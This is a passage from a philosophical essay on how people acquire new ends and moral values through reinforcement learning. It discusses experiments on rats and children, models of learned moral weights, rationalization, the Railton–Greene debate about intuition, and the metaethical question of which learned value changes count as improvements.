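One is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something becomes rewarding because it has regularly come before a reward. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, tested whether this process leads rats to value something for its own sake. As Rigoli describes the experiment, the rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Finally, the rats were given a lever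 that produced the cue but no sugar water. They pressed it repeatedly, although they should have ignored it if they wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar water.

Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, because it acquired a stored value through model-free learning and that value then entered the reward function. However, temporal-difference learning can explain the result with a fixed reward function, because the lever leads to a cue that already has a stored value. Suppose that value is 0.8, which the illness left unchanged because the cue played no part in that stage. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.2, the first press raises the value of pressing from 0 to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. On this account, the cue's own reward is 0 throughout, and the rat presses because its estimate of the cue's value is out of date.

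The two explanations make different predictions about what happens later. If the cue has only a stored value, that value should shrink by a fifth each time the cue appears without sugar water, and fall below 0.1 after ten appearances. If the cue has become an end, with a reward of its own, the rat should go on working for it. Animals do gradually stop working for such cues, which favours the explanation that the stored value is an outdated estimate. But Rigoli points out that in related experiments, responses that have died out often return in a new place or after a delay. The cue's value might therefore be dormant rather than lost, but nobody has studied this systematically.

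Rigoli anticipates the objection that a stored value, by definition, can't be part of the reward function. Rigoli finds this too strict, because anyone who thinks rewards can be learned must accept that the reward function includes some learned values. That seems fair, but it makes the difference between a means and an end depend partly on how long a value lasts once it no longer leads to anything else.

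A learned value may be more likely to outlast the original reward if it is linked to that reward only indirectly. In another experiment, animals learned that a first cue signalled food and then that a tone signalled the first cue. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the first cue but still responded to the tone. If people are similar, a child might lose interest in gold stars when they stop bringing treats, yet still value the neat handwriting that used to earn the stars. Researchers have not yet checked whether animals would also work to obtain the tone.

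### Wanting what others want

The other route is *imitative incentive learning*, in which people work out what someone else is pursuing and begin to pursue it themselves. Rigoli's best evidence is a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, receiving a plastic disc for each correct response did not improve the children's performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children were doing. After that, receiving discs did improve their performance.

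Better-known studies of social influence allow other explanations. Najar's participants may have learned only which symbol paid more, which is a means and not a new thing to care about. In a 2004 experiment, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money harder, but only if they already cared about it. In a 2015 experiment, participants chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones on behalf of a partner, and their own preferences then moved towards the partner's. But the partner's feedback told them when their choice matched the partner's, and this approval may have been a reward.

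The disc experiment avoids these problems, since the discs never led to anything else the children wanted. Still, a child who sees others collecting discs may suppose that discs are good for something, or that adults give them to children who do well. Either belief would make the child want the discs as a means to something else. The experimenters could have tested for this by telling the children that the discs were useless and that nobody minded who had them.

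### From plastic discs to moral ends

Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has shown conditioned reinforcement creating an end as abstract as being generous, but suggests how it might happen. Suppose a woman's community approves when she attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and defers to her parents, and she comes to value each of these for itself. Her brain may then infer that all three show respect for tradition, which becomes an end she pursues even in situations where nobody has ever rewarded it. Her brain could instead infer that the end is pleasing her parents, since the same three habits fit that too.

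In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) apply both routes to whole societies. They imagine a serf in medieval France whose lord punishes disobedience. He suffers some of these punishments, hears about others and sees his fellow serfs obey, until obedience becomes an end for him. He copies other serfs rather than nobles, whom he regards as too different from himself. When a society's structure changes, Rigoli and Lennon expect new rewards and punishments to pull people towards new ends, while imitation holds them to the old ones.

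The example is hypothetical and would be hard to test historically, because a serf who still bows after the lord has lost his power may value obedience for its own sake or may expect the lord to come back. The example also shows that these processes do little to select moral ends over others. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were later more likely to attack it themselves. Rigoli suggests that they may have adopted damage to the doll as an end. The evidence makes it plausible that people can acquire ends by learning, but it comes from studies using cues and discs. A theory of moral ends would also have to explain why someone who has seen both generosity and cruelty adopts generosity rather than cruelty.

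### Concern that grows when it pays

A person who comes to care about strangers gives more moral weight to their welfare. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, propose that people learn these weights through reinforcement. If considering someone's welfare leads to a better outcome than the agent expected, that person's weight rises, and if the outcome is worse, it falls. Fornari and colleagues, by contrast, treated the weight on another person's pain as a stable trait and modelled only what people learned about the outcomes.

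A simple version with invented numbers shows how such learning could work. Samira sells rugs. She gives strangers' welfare a weight of 0.1 and expects a reward of 0 from considering it. She points out a flaw in a rug to a stranger, who is so impressed that he brings his friends to her stall. This outcome is worth +1, so the prediction error is 1. If the weight changes by a tenth of the error and her expectation by a fifth, both rise to 0.2. The next such outcome gives an error of 0.8 and raises the weight to 0.28. If considerateness keeps leading to outcomes worth +1, the weight levels off at 0.6. In a town where strangers took advantage of her, a first outcome of −1 would reduce the weight from 0.1 to 0.

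Spiteri and colleagues simulated agents in market environments, which rewarded cooperation with strangers, and in non-market environments, which rewarded exploiting them. The mechanism reproduced two findings that link markets with generosity. The first comes from the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. Across small-scale societies, people more involved in markets tend to offer more. The second comes from studies in which researchers leave *lost letters* in public places to see how many people post them. Across 188 Italian municipalities, people tended to post a larger share of the letters where involvement in markets was greater.

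The simulations show that this mechanism could produce both patterns, but not that it did. The modellers decided which environment would reward cooperation, and almost any learner who responds to reward would become more considerate there. People in market towns might instead have learned that strangers are less dangerous than they thought, or picked up a local norm about lost property. Researchers would have better evidence if they measured people's weights before and after those people began trading, and found that the weights rose most in those whose considerateness had been rewarded more than they expected.

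Even if the model is right, we might ask whether Samira has come to care about strangers or about sales. How a concern began doesn't settle this. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but parents don't love their children for the sake of their genes. The dictator game and the lost letters are useful because the other person usually can't repay the favour, so someone who posts a stranger's letter is unlikely to be doing it to get something back.

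She might, however, have only a stored value for posting letters. In that case, she would have no reason to be pleased if she saw someone else pick up the letter and post it, whereas if she gave weight to the addressee's welfare, she should be nearly as pleased as if she had posted it herself.

Samira's concern also still depends on results. In the simple version, her weight for strangers always equals 0.1 plus half of what she expects to gain from considering them. If customers stopped rewarding her honesty, her expected gain would return to 0 and her weight to 0.1. We would doubt a man's love for a friend if it rose and fell this closely with what he gained from the friend.

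Those who can't repay anyone do worst under such a rule, such as a cow, which will never bring Ines more customers. In Huck's Missouri, the market rewarded disregard for enslaved people's welfare, since Miss Watson could get $800 for selling Jim down the river. People may learn from markets to consider the welfare of their customers but not of those they sell.

All this assumes that a good outcome means a profit. But in the abstract of his UC Irvine talk, Lieder describes people learning from consequences that are morally better in their own view, so a good outcome might be that the stranger is better off. That is less selfish, but it brings back the circularity objection, because Samira can't count the stranger's benefit as a good outcome unless she already gives it some weight.

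As with Nora and Tom, the best answer is that people can mind an outcome they failed to foresee. The talk also reports that people became more willing to help strangers in need after researchers guided them through the most significant consequences of a past decision. Someone who learns in this way starts to consider, before she acts, outcomes that she already minded afterwards. This is easier to admire than concern for the sake of profit, but she may not have come to care about anything new for its own sake, since her reward function could have been the same all along.

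### Inferring aims from habits

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes a way of acquiring ends that needs no new outcome. People often act first and find reasons afterwards. Cushman thinks this can be useful, although psychologists usually treat it as a failing. In his account, instincts, habits and social norms contain lessons that a person has never put into words. She can make those lessons available to her reasoning by inferring the beliefs and desires that would have made her action sensible, and then adopting them. For example, pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because custom forbids it. A woman who concludes that the seafood must be dangerous is right about most of the forbidden kinds, and she can then work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby either.

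This inference reverses planning, which starts from beliefs and desires and arrives at an action. Here a person starts from the action and uses Bayes' rule to infer the beliefs and desires behind it. In the version where Ines chooses beans only out of habit, after a year in which the canteen served nothing else, she wonders why she chooses them and considers two explanations. She thinks it 20% likely that she cares about animals and 80% likely that she cares only about taste. She would choose beans 95% of the time if she cared about animals, and 30% of the time if she cared only about taste. After noticing that she chose beans at one lunch, she should put the chance that she cares about animals at 44%, and after three such lunches, at 89%.

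Ines is wrong about her motive, because habit alone explains the beans. But if she now adopts the concern she has attributed to herself, she will also give up her fur collar, and her reward function will have changed. Cushman calls such an inference a "useful fiction". It differs from working out what other people value because Ines is interpreting her own conduct.

There is evidence that people adopt new preferences. In a 2010 experiment, researchers tricked participants into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Participants who thought they had chosen Greece, for example, came to like it more than before, and those who thought they had chosen Thailand showed the opposite change. Since they had not really chosen, they can't have been discovering an existing preference. But liking a destination a little more is very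 different from acquiring a moral concern.

Habits also raise a difficulty that instincts and norms don't. A person forms habits by pursuing rewards she already values, so a habit of eating cake can't reveal anything new about whether she likes cake. Cushman replies that a habit can contain information about means. A tennis player who always runs to the net after serving may never have worked out that this wins points. When she notices the habit, she can make getting to the net one of her goals. Like the rats' cue, this goal starts as a means, and Cushman's argument does not show that she comes to value it for its own sake.

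The most serious of the replies published with Cushman's article comes from Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who argue that people rationalise to protect their reputations. People are less likely to rationalise what they did in private, but an audience should make little difference if rationalising served to improve their decisions. In one study, being asked to justify their decisions made people in Hong Kong choose compromise options more often and Americans choose them less often. Both groups moved towards what their own society would find acceptable. Altay and Mercier add that people stick to the reasons they have given because they would otherwise lose others' trust. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, also doubt that the purpose of rationalising is to give people truer beliefs.

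On this view, Ines says she cares about animals because that sounds better than admitting to a habit, and she then has to live up to it. She may really come to care, but what she comes to care about depends on what her audience admires, not on any lesson in her habit. This view explains the effect of an audience better than Cushman's theory does. It is worse at explaining two other findings Cushman cites, that monkeys come to prefer what they chose and that people do so even when they can't remember choosing it. Perhaps a simple tendency to favour one's own choices evolved early and doesn't depend on an audience, while giving reasons for those choices is social.

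*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) makes a different objection, that rationalisation is unlikely to be adaptive in many important areas. Morality may well be one of them. A slave owner who notices that he gives orders all day may infer that some people are fit only to obey. His habit has served him well, and the belief may too, but the belief is false and makes him a worse person. Cushman measures improvement by biological fitness and leaves philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want.

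### Old scores and new scores

Sometimes a person can foresee a change in what she values for its own sake. A friend offers Ines a month's work at a sanctuary for old farm animals, and everyone who has worked there has come back caring about what happens to cattle. She now scores an animal's suffering at 0, although she thinks it 90% likely that the cow in the canteen's stew suffered. After the month she would score it at −3. As before, she values the taste of beef at +2 and the taste of beans at +1.

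| | Lunch she would choose | Worth by her old scores | Worth by her new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | Beef | 2 | 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 |
| She goes to the sanctuary | Beans | 1 | 1 |

By her old scores, Ines loses 1 at every lunch she goes to, but by her new ones she would have lost 1.7 by staying at home. Each reward function gives a higher score to the life that suits it, so neither is a neutral measure of the change. Ines also can't rely on the fact that everyone who went is glad they did, because if she spent the month with a gang and learned to enjoy frightening people, she might be glad of that too.

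The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences give people knowledge they could not get any other way, such as how a new fruit tastes. Some also change what a person most wants, and becoming a parent may do both. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say it is wonderful, but they now have a vampire's preferences.

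In reinforcement-learning terms, Ines can't estimate what the experience would be like, and her reward function would also change. Rats can have the first problem. Rigoli describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. When they were later full, they pressed as often as hungry rats did, as long as no food arrived. They slowed down only after eating the food on a full stomach and finding that it was no longer worth much. Ines, too, may have to look after a cow to find out what that is like. But even a perfect forecast of her feelings would leave her with two reward functions and no way to choose between them.

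Paul suggests that people can make such choices by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This gives Ines a reason to go that doesn't depend on how she scores suffering. However, curiosity could just as easily lead her to join the gang, so it wouldn't work as a test of moral improvement, and Paul does not offer it as one.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people acquire most new values gradually and through their own efforts. Callard's example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she senses that classical music has a value she can't yet hear. The prospect of a good grade may help motivate her, but if it were her only reason, she would not be trying to learn to love music. Callard calls her real reason *proleptic*, because she is acting in anticipation of a value she only partly grasps. The student already regards her present taste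 as inadequate and measures her progress by the appreciation she hopes to reach.

Ines could go to the sanctuary in the same spirit, having noticed that her friend sees something in animals that she misses. The table leaves this out, because it lists only one set of scores for her before the month and another after it. An aspiring Ines would already suspect that her first scores were wrong, even though she didn't yet have better ones.

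A modeller could represent her as uncertain about her own reward function. Suppose she thinks it 70% likely that a cow's suffering deserves a score of 0 and 30% likely that it deserves −3. The average is −0.9, which makes the beef worth 2 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.19, so she still prefers it to beans. If the month at the sanctuary raised the probability of −3 from 30% to 80%, the average would be −2.4, the beef would be worth −0.16, and she would switch.

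This treats a new end as a new estimate, which removes the conflict between old and new scores. But an estimate has to be about something that can make it right or wrong. What happened to a cow determines whether she is right that it suffered, but her estimate of the score that suffering deserves would have to be about how bad suffering is, and the model does not explain how a month of feeding cattle gives her evidence about that. A gang recruit may also sense that older members see something in the gang's code, work hard to see it too, and succeed. To call her change an education and the recruit's a corruption, we need a moral standard from outside the model.

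### Could one reward govern the change?

Perhaps the reward function never changes completely. If the old and the new Ines share some deeper reward, it could judge between them.

Cushman's theory suggests biological fitness as a standard, since it stays constant while a person's desires change. Fitness doesn't favour either version of Ines in advance, but it is the wrong standard. Caring about other people's cattle probably won't increase the number of her descendants, and that is no objection to caring about them. Ines also doesn't pursue fitness, so it can't be her reason for going.

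Innate rewards such as company are at least things she wants. If caring about cows helped her make friends at the sanctuary, the change would satisfy her liking for company. But so would coming to care about anything else those friends happened to care about. And if her concern for cows depended on this reward, it should fade when she lost touch with those friends, which would mean it was a means to friendship.

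A higher-order standard looks more promising. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute external and internal alignment to *meta-values*, such as a preference for consistency. Suppose Ines scores a dog's suffering at −3 and a cow's at 0, finds no relevant difference between them, and loses 2 points for as long as the inconsistency bothers her. She can remove it by minding cows more or by minding dogs less. If she minded cows more, she would lose 1 point at every lunch by her old scores. If she minded dogs less, she would lose very little, because she rarely meets a dog in trouble. A constant reward for consistency could therefore lead her to stop caring about dogs.

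A higher-order reward for giving all suffering the weight it deserves would rule this out. But it would favour the right change only because the answer was already built into it, as in Sripada's example of a reward for doing whatever morality requires. People also revise their higher-order standards. Someone who grew up putting loyalty first may come to think that fairness should decide when loyalty counts. If only a still higher reward could justify that change, the same question would arise about that reward.

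Few people change all their ends at once, though. Both versions of Ines value honesty and want her family to be well, so both would object if the sanctuary had lied to her about farming or turned her against her parents. Ends that survive the change can therefore be grounds for objecting to some ways of bringing it about. They can't settle how much a cow's suffering should count, because the old and new scores differ on that.

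## When a learned change is a moral improvement

A reinforcement-learning model could perfectly predict both Ines's new concern for cattle and the gang recruit's new taste for frightening people without showing which change was for the better. Some philosophers hope that facts about learning can help settle this question, because an intuition based on a lifetime of relevant experience seems more trustworthy than a crude reflex.

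### Railton's case for trusting intuition

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, defends moral intuitions, the moral judgments people make without deliberating. Other researchers had traced these to fast, automatic emotional responses. Railton replies that the emotional system learns flexibly and can make people sensitive to real features of a situation that they couldn't put into words.

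*The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) retells Railton's main example, in which an invented defence lawyer in a murder trial has given the jury overwhelming evidence but increasingly feels that she isn't reaching them. She drops her usual detached, meticulous manner, speaks from the heart and wins. The jurors had found her manner cold and condescending, and she had sensed this before she understood it. Her feeling can't have been a mere habit, since it led her to abandon her habitual manner. Railton compares intuitions of this kind to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical, which draws on a great deal of learning that the speaker can't describe.

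Railton takes a similar view of a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. A brother and sister at college decide to sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong, and some keep saying so after admitting that they can't give a convincing reason. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*. Railton thinks these people may have noticed, without being able to explain it, that the pair were taking a serious risk with their relationship. He compares this to playing Russian roulette, which is unwise even though five in six players survive a round.

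Railton's explanation is a plausible defence of the judgment, but it doesn't show that people were responding to recklessness. An experimenter could test this by persuading them that the relationship was never at risk and asking again. If they condemned the pair just as strongly, the explanation would look more like a good argument someone else found for their judgment than the reason they made it.

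### Greene's two conditions

Greene accepts that learning can produce good intuitions, but only if the learner has good data and good training. Good data means cases that represent the problems she will later face. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean, but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Good training means feedback that matches the values she holds. An instructor who praises every large catch is no use to someone who wants to fish sustainably.

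Either condition can fail while the update rule works perfectly. Suppose traders from the next valley are honest in 90% of their deals. If an honest deal is worth +1 and a dishonest one −1, dealing with them is worth 0.8 on average. But Samira, the rug seller, hears only about deals that end in court, and in 70% of those the valley trader had cheated. The value she stores for dealing with them therefore settles around 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Her sample is skewed, and hearing about ordinary deals would correct her.

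Now suppose that she trades with the valley every week and does well, but her relatives snub her each time, which lowers her reward by 1.5. The value settles at around 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, and further deals only bring it closer to that figure. This is an accurate estimate of what she will experience, but her relatives' disapproval has no bearing on how valley traders deserve to be treated.

Greene thinks this second problem is common in disputes between groups. Most people learn not to hit, steal or lie from feedback that serves everyone in their group reasonably well. But on abortion, capital punishment or climate change, they may mainly learn which opinions their neighbours approve of. The same process then strengthens opposing intuitions on each side. Greene argues that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This is true of opposed pairs of intuitions,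 since at least one in each pair must be wrong, but it doesn't follow that at least half of people are wrong. If 80 people in 100 have the right intuition about capital punishment, only 20 are wrong.

The lawyer's client belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and she succeeds partly by persuading the jurors to set aside racial bias. Greene imagines a prosecutor who is even better at sensing what moves a jury. This prosecutor plays on the jurors' prejudices, obscures the evidence and gets an innocent man convicted. He learned his intuitions about juries in the same way the lawyer did.

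Greene also worries about philosophers' frequent use of imaginary cases to test moral theories. Someone who learned to recoil from violence because it usually does harm will also recoil when a story stipulates that violence does the most good, as in the footbridge case. Greene compares this reaction to a rat's habit of pressing a lever for food it doesn't want, and suggests that a philosopher might mistake such a habit for a duty.

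Some of these cases are less realistic than they look. The philosopher John Rawls objected that *utilitarianism*, the view that we should maximise everyone's total happiness, could in some circumstances approve of slavery. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half her life to own a slave for the other half. If nobody would, slavery could maximise happiness only in a world very unlike ours, and our horror of slavery comes from the world we live in.

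But people may not accept what such stories stipulate. In a 2009 study, Greene and colleagues found that people who doubted that pushing the man would certainly save the five were more likely to call pushing him wrong. Their experience may have been a good guide to the situation they were imagining.

### What evidence would divide them

Greene describes his disagreement with Railton as one of emphasis, and they agree on how learning works. Railton had already written that intuitions provide only provisional support and can be no better than the experience and concepts behind them. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* draws the stricter conclusion that philosophers aren't entitled to rely on intuitions, even those from sophisticated learning, without giving reasons to trust them.

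Greene and Railton differ more clearly about what people are reacting to in the footbridge case. Greene thinks the reaction is mainly a learned aversion to a type of act. Railton suspects that people imagine the whole scene, including what sort of person could do such a thing. To explore this, he polled ethics students on new cases. In *Beckon*, you wave a large man towards you, he steps in front of the trolley, and his body stops it. In *Wave*, you wave five workers off the track, but another man misunderstands, steps onto it and dies. In *Bus*, you push a man into a suicide bomber who is about to board a crowded bus, which kills both of them but saves five passengers. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question.

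| Case | Said one should act | Would trust a friend less for acting | Would trust a friend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | 85% | 18% | 26% |
| Push | 41% | 78% | 0% |
| Wave | 87% | 13% | 20% |
| Beckon | 42% | 79% | 0% |
| Bus | 70% | 20% | 41% |

The students judged the gestures in Beckon and Wave as differently as they judged pushing the man and diverting the trolley, even though the two gestures are almost identical. In Bus, most of them approved of a push. And 41% said one should push the man off the footbridge, but nobody would trust a friend more for doing it, so they weren't simply distrusting anyone whose choice they disagreed with.

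These were informal polls, and the students saw one another's answers between questions. A defender of the stored-value explanation could also reply that the relevant action in Beckon is "luring someone to his death", which has its own history of bad outcomes. A better test would describe the person who pushes in the footbridge case as unusually compassionate and horrified at what she is about to do. People should condemn her less if they are judging character, but her feelings should make little difference if they are responding to a stored aversion to pushing.

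A further experiment could distinguish the effects of bad data from those of bad training. Railton stresses skewed experience, and notes that members of stigmatised groups often share the prevailing prejudice against their own group, which tribal loyalty doesn't explain. He also cites evidence that working with people from another group towards a common goal reduces unconscious bias, even in those who still express prejudice openly. An experimenter could arrange such contact for two sets of people, only one of which has friends who mock them for it. If both sets changed equally, their earlier experience would have been the main problem. If the mocked set changed much less, Greene would be right to worry about training.

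Some children seem to escape their group's training altogether. Railton describes research on children who refuse meat from about the age of six, although their families eat it. They give animal suffering as their reason more often than children from vegetarian families do. May credits the change in attitudes to gay people largely to love for friends and relatives who came out. Greene suggests that racial prejudice has been slower to change because racist white parents don't discover that their child is Black. Both observations suggest that people can unlearn a group's prejudice if they care about someone it harms.

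None of this evidence would measure how often moral intuitions are correct. We can score a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained, but to score people's intuitions about capital punishment, we would first have to know whether capital punishment is wrong.

### The missing moral premise

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, raised this difficulty against Greene and Peter Singer, who had used brain scans to argue that we should distrust intuitions against harming one person to save several. Berker first argues that we can't dismiss an intuition just because it is emotional, since emotions may be a good way to notice what matters. He also argues that we can't call it an unreliable mental shortcut unless we already know some of the right answers. And if evolution discredits the intuition against such harm, he argues, it also casts doubt on the intuition in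 favour of saving more lives, which has an evolutionary history too.

Berker finds a better argument in their work:

1. The intuition against pushing responds to how personal a harm is, as when someone uses her bare hands.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So the intuition responds to something morally irrelevant, and we shouldn't trust it.

The second premise is a moral claim, so brain scans can't establish it. Once we accept it, Berker argues, we no longer need the scans, because the argument would be just as good if the intuition had nothing to do with emotion. The first premise is also doubtful. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can save them by rotating the tray, but it will crush a bystander. That is a fairly personal way to kill someone, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. People must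 be responding to some other feature of the footbridge case, and until we know which, we can't say it is irrelevant.

Greene's later argument about bad data also needs a moral premise, because we can't decide whether a sample is representative without deciding what makes the acts in it wrong. Greene considers the footbridge unrepresentative because violence there has good results. But suppose that violence is wrong partly because it uses people against their will. Every push in Maya's childhood did that, and so does pushing the man. Her experience would then represent the footbridge in the respect that matters.

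The objection applies equally to Railton. Suppose the polls are right and only a callous person could push the man. We can conclude that pushing is wrong only if we also assume that an act is wrong whenever a decent person couldn't bring herself to do it. That isn't obvious, since a surgeon before anaesthetics needed unusual coldness to saw off a leg, and this didn't make amputation wrong. Railton doesn't claim that a pusher's bad character is a decisive reason to let five people die. By the end of one term, 56% of a class thought one should push the man.

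Facts about an intuition's origin can still matter a great deal when everyone accepts the moral premise. For example, nearly all of us agree that a juror's verdict shouldn't depend on the defendant's skin colour. A juror may sincerely believe that hers doesn't, and perhaps only an experiment could show her that it does. Berker allows brain research a smaller role, as a source of hints about what a judgment responds to. But when people disagree about the moral premise, as they do in the footbridge case, learning where their intuitions came from won't settle the dispute.

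If moral thought depends on feelings, we can't avoid the problem by giving them up. Eckl (2025), in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, argues that this dependence is a reason to examine our feelings more critically. Ines could do that by asking whether she would mind a cow's suffering more if cows were as appealing as dogs. She would still have to judge whether being appealing should count.

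### An optimal policy for every reward function

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, look for objectivity in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They treat a person as an agent with a finite number of possible situations and actions, and rewards of limited size. By a standard theorem, such an agent always has an *optimal policy*, one that earns at least as much expected discounted reward as any other. This policy need only specify one action for each situation. They call it "objective ethical principles" and argue that people can discover it by trial and error.

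The theorem about learning applies only if the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, so a person who learned ethics this way would have to commit every possible wrong again and again. Her learning rates must also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit and fast enough that the sum of their squares stays finite. A rate of 1/*n* the *n*th time she tries an action meets both requirements. Nora's rate stays at 0.2 instead of shrinking, so if outcomes varied by chance, her values would never settle.

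Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho also rely on a theorem that gives the direction in which a small change to a policy increases reward most. But an agent that follows this direction may end up with a policy that no small change would improve, even if a very different policy would be much better.

A more basic problem, which would remain even if people learned perfectly, is that any policy naming one action for each situation is optimal under some reward function. A bully's policy, for example, is optimal if the reward is +1 for whatever he would do and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, his policy earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, and no policy can earn more. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any such policy until someone has chosen the reward function.

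Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho partly recognise this. They say that a reward function based on one person's interests leads to egoism, while one based on everyone's happiness leads to utilitarianism. They also attribute moral disagreement between cultures to differences in reward functions. On their definition, then, the egoist and the utilitarian each have an objective ethic, though these ethics require different actions. "Objective" here means only that there is a correct answer to how to maximise whatever one has decided to count.

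Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho suggest human survival as the reward, because natural selection favours it. Suppose one policy leaves everybody free and gives humanity a 99.0% chance of surviving the next century, and another enslaves a tenth of the population and raises the chance to 99.1%. The second policy is better if only survival counts, so most of us would conclude that other things count too. The fact that evolution favours survival doesn't show otherwise, for the reason Berker gives. In their conclusion, Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho accept that the reward function is "the main point where reflection is needed".

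### What could make a reward function correct

Philosophers disagree about whether anything could make a reward function morally correct. A *moral realist* holds that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If a cow's suffering matters, someone who scores it at 0 is wrong, just as they could be wrong about the cow's weight. On this view, the correct reward function scores outcomes and actions as they deserve, and a learned change is an improvement if it brings a person closer to that function.

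A realist still has to explain how people find out what outcomes deserve. *Moral Experience* distinguishes two answers. Rationalists hold that moral knowledge comes from reason alone, and that experience only teaches us non-moral facts, such as what happens on farms. Moral empiricists hold that experience of particular situations can reveal what is right or wrong. If the empiricists are right, Ines could gain moral knowledge directly from her experience at the sanctuary, whereas on the rationalist view she could only learn non-moral facts to reason from.

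The circularity objection creates a difficulty for empiricists. If Ines's rewards didn't already reflect the moral facts, no amount of learning from them would lead her there, except by luck. The philosopher Sharon Street makes a similar argument about evolution. Moral beliefs could have helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not they were true, so if moral facts are independent of us, we have little reason to think that evolution led us to them. (Berker doesn't find this argument convincing.)

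An empiricist could reply that some rewards give us access to moral facts. Railton points to evidence that when people empathise with someone in pain, they mainly share the unpleasantness of the pain rather than the physical sensation. If pain is bad because of how it feels, empathy gives them some access to what makes it bad. But a torturer may know exactly how his victim feels and still assign that feeling a reward of +1. The realist has to say that the torturer is mistaken, even though he may never discover this through his own learning.

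*Constructivists* hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept after a suitable process of reflection. In one version, the correct reward function for Ines is the one she would reach by her own standards if she knew all the relevant facts and had removed every inconsistency. This explains why it is worth finding out about farms and comparing cows with dogs, and why moral truth should matter to her, since that truth comes from standards she already holds.

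However, people who start with different standards may end up in different places. A consistent gang member, who would accept being terrorised if he were weak, might reflect for years without changing his standards. Some constructivists accept that he would have made no mistake. Others require reasons that everyone affected could accept, which would rule out terrorising people. But this adds a standard of fairness, and they would need to explain why the gang member should care about it.

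*Expressivists* hold that moral judgments mainly express attitudes, such as approval or a commitment to act in a certain way, and don't describe a separate set of facts. On this view, if Ines says that her new reward function is better than her old one, she is endorsing the new one. She has no neutral position from which to choose between them, and she doesn't need one to condemn the gang. She can also admit that she may be wrong now, meaning that further experience or thought might change her mind in ways she would approve of. Expressivists have more difficulty explaining how she could be wrong in a way that no improvement she would approve of could ever reveal.

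Experiments on learning can't show which of these views is right, because all three are compatible with the same learning curves. But the views differ on what Samira should conclude when she discovers that her dislike of valley traders comes from her relatives' snubs. A realist would say that the snubs are no evidence about the traders, so her dislike has lost its support. A constructivist who starts from Samira's own standards would say that the discovery matters if those standards oppose judging people this way. An expressivist would say that when she calls her dislike a prejudice, she expresses disapproval of forming attitudes like that. The last two answers depend partly on how a change came about, and so does the difference between education and indoctrination.

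### The same policy by two routes

Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people can't avoid acquiring new values, because they keep meeting situations they have no view on. The next essay in the series is about which ways of acquiring values are legitimate. In one example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and comes to love jazz. In another, Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Most of us would object to what happened to Elsa, even though nothing is wrong with loving jazz.

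Ammann proposes that the difference lies largely in self-determination. Daniel chose to explore jazz, and could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at any time. The cult took most of that control away from Elsa, even if she first went along freely. Ammann counts a third case as partly legitimate, that of Finley, who became obsessed with jazz after a website kept recommending videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed its recommendations to make money, and such sites can be hard to leave.

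The proposal is hard to apply to children. A toddler doesn't choose to learn that hitting is wrong, and can't leave if he dislikes the lessons, but few of us would call this indoctrination. Perhaps the test for a child should be whether his upbringing later lets him question what he learned. Ammann regards the account as a starting point and names parenting and education as cases to test it on. Even adults may reasonably agree to a change they can't interrupt, such as addiction treatment in a locked facility.

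A reinforcement-learning model can end up with the same policy and stored values for two people who learned a moral rule in different ways. Suppose Ruth and Marta both learn to keep promises. Ruth's teacher explains why promises matter, answers her objections and lets her discuss exceptions, while Marta grows up in a sect that punishes questions. In the model, each girl starts with a value of 0 for keeping a promise, has a learning rate of 0.2 and has ten experiences with a reward of +1. Both values rise to about 0.89. If breaking a promise has a value of 0 and β is 3, both girls keep their promises about 94% of the time.

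Their world models may differ, since Ruth probably knows more about what happens when people break promises and why they sometimes should. But a clever sect could teach Marta all of that, along with an answer to every objection. Some of those answers might be fallacies, but a fallacy can leave the same stored value as a sound reason, as with Vera's argument about beef.

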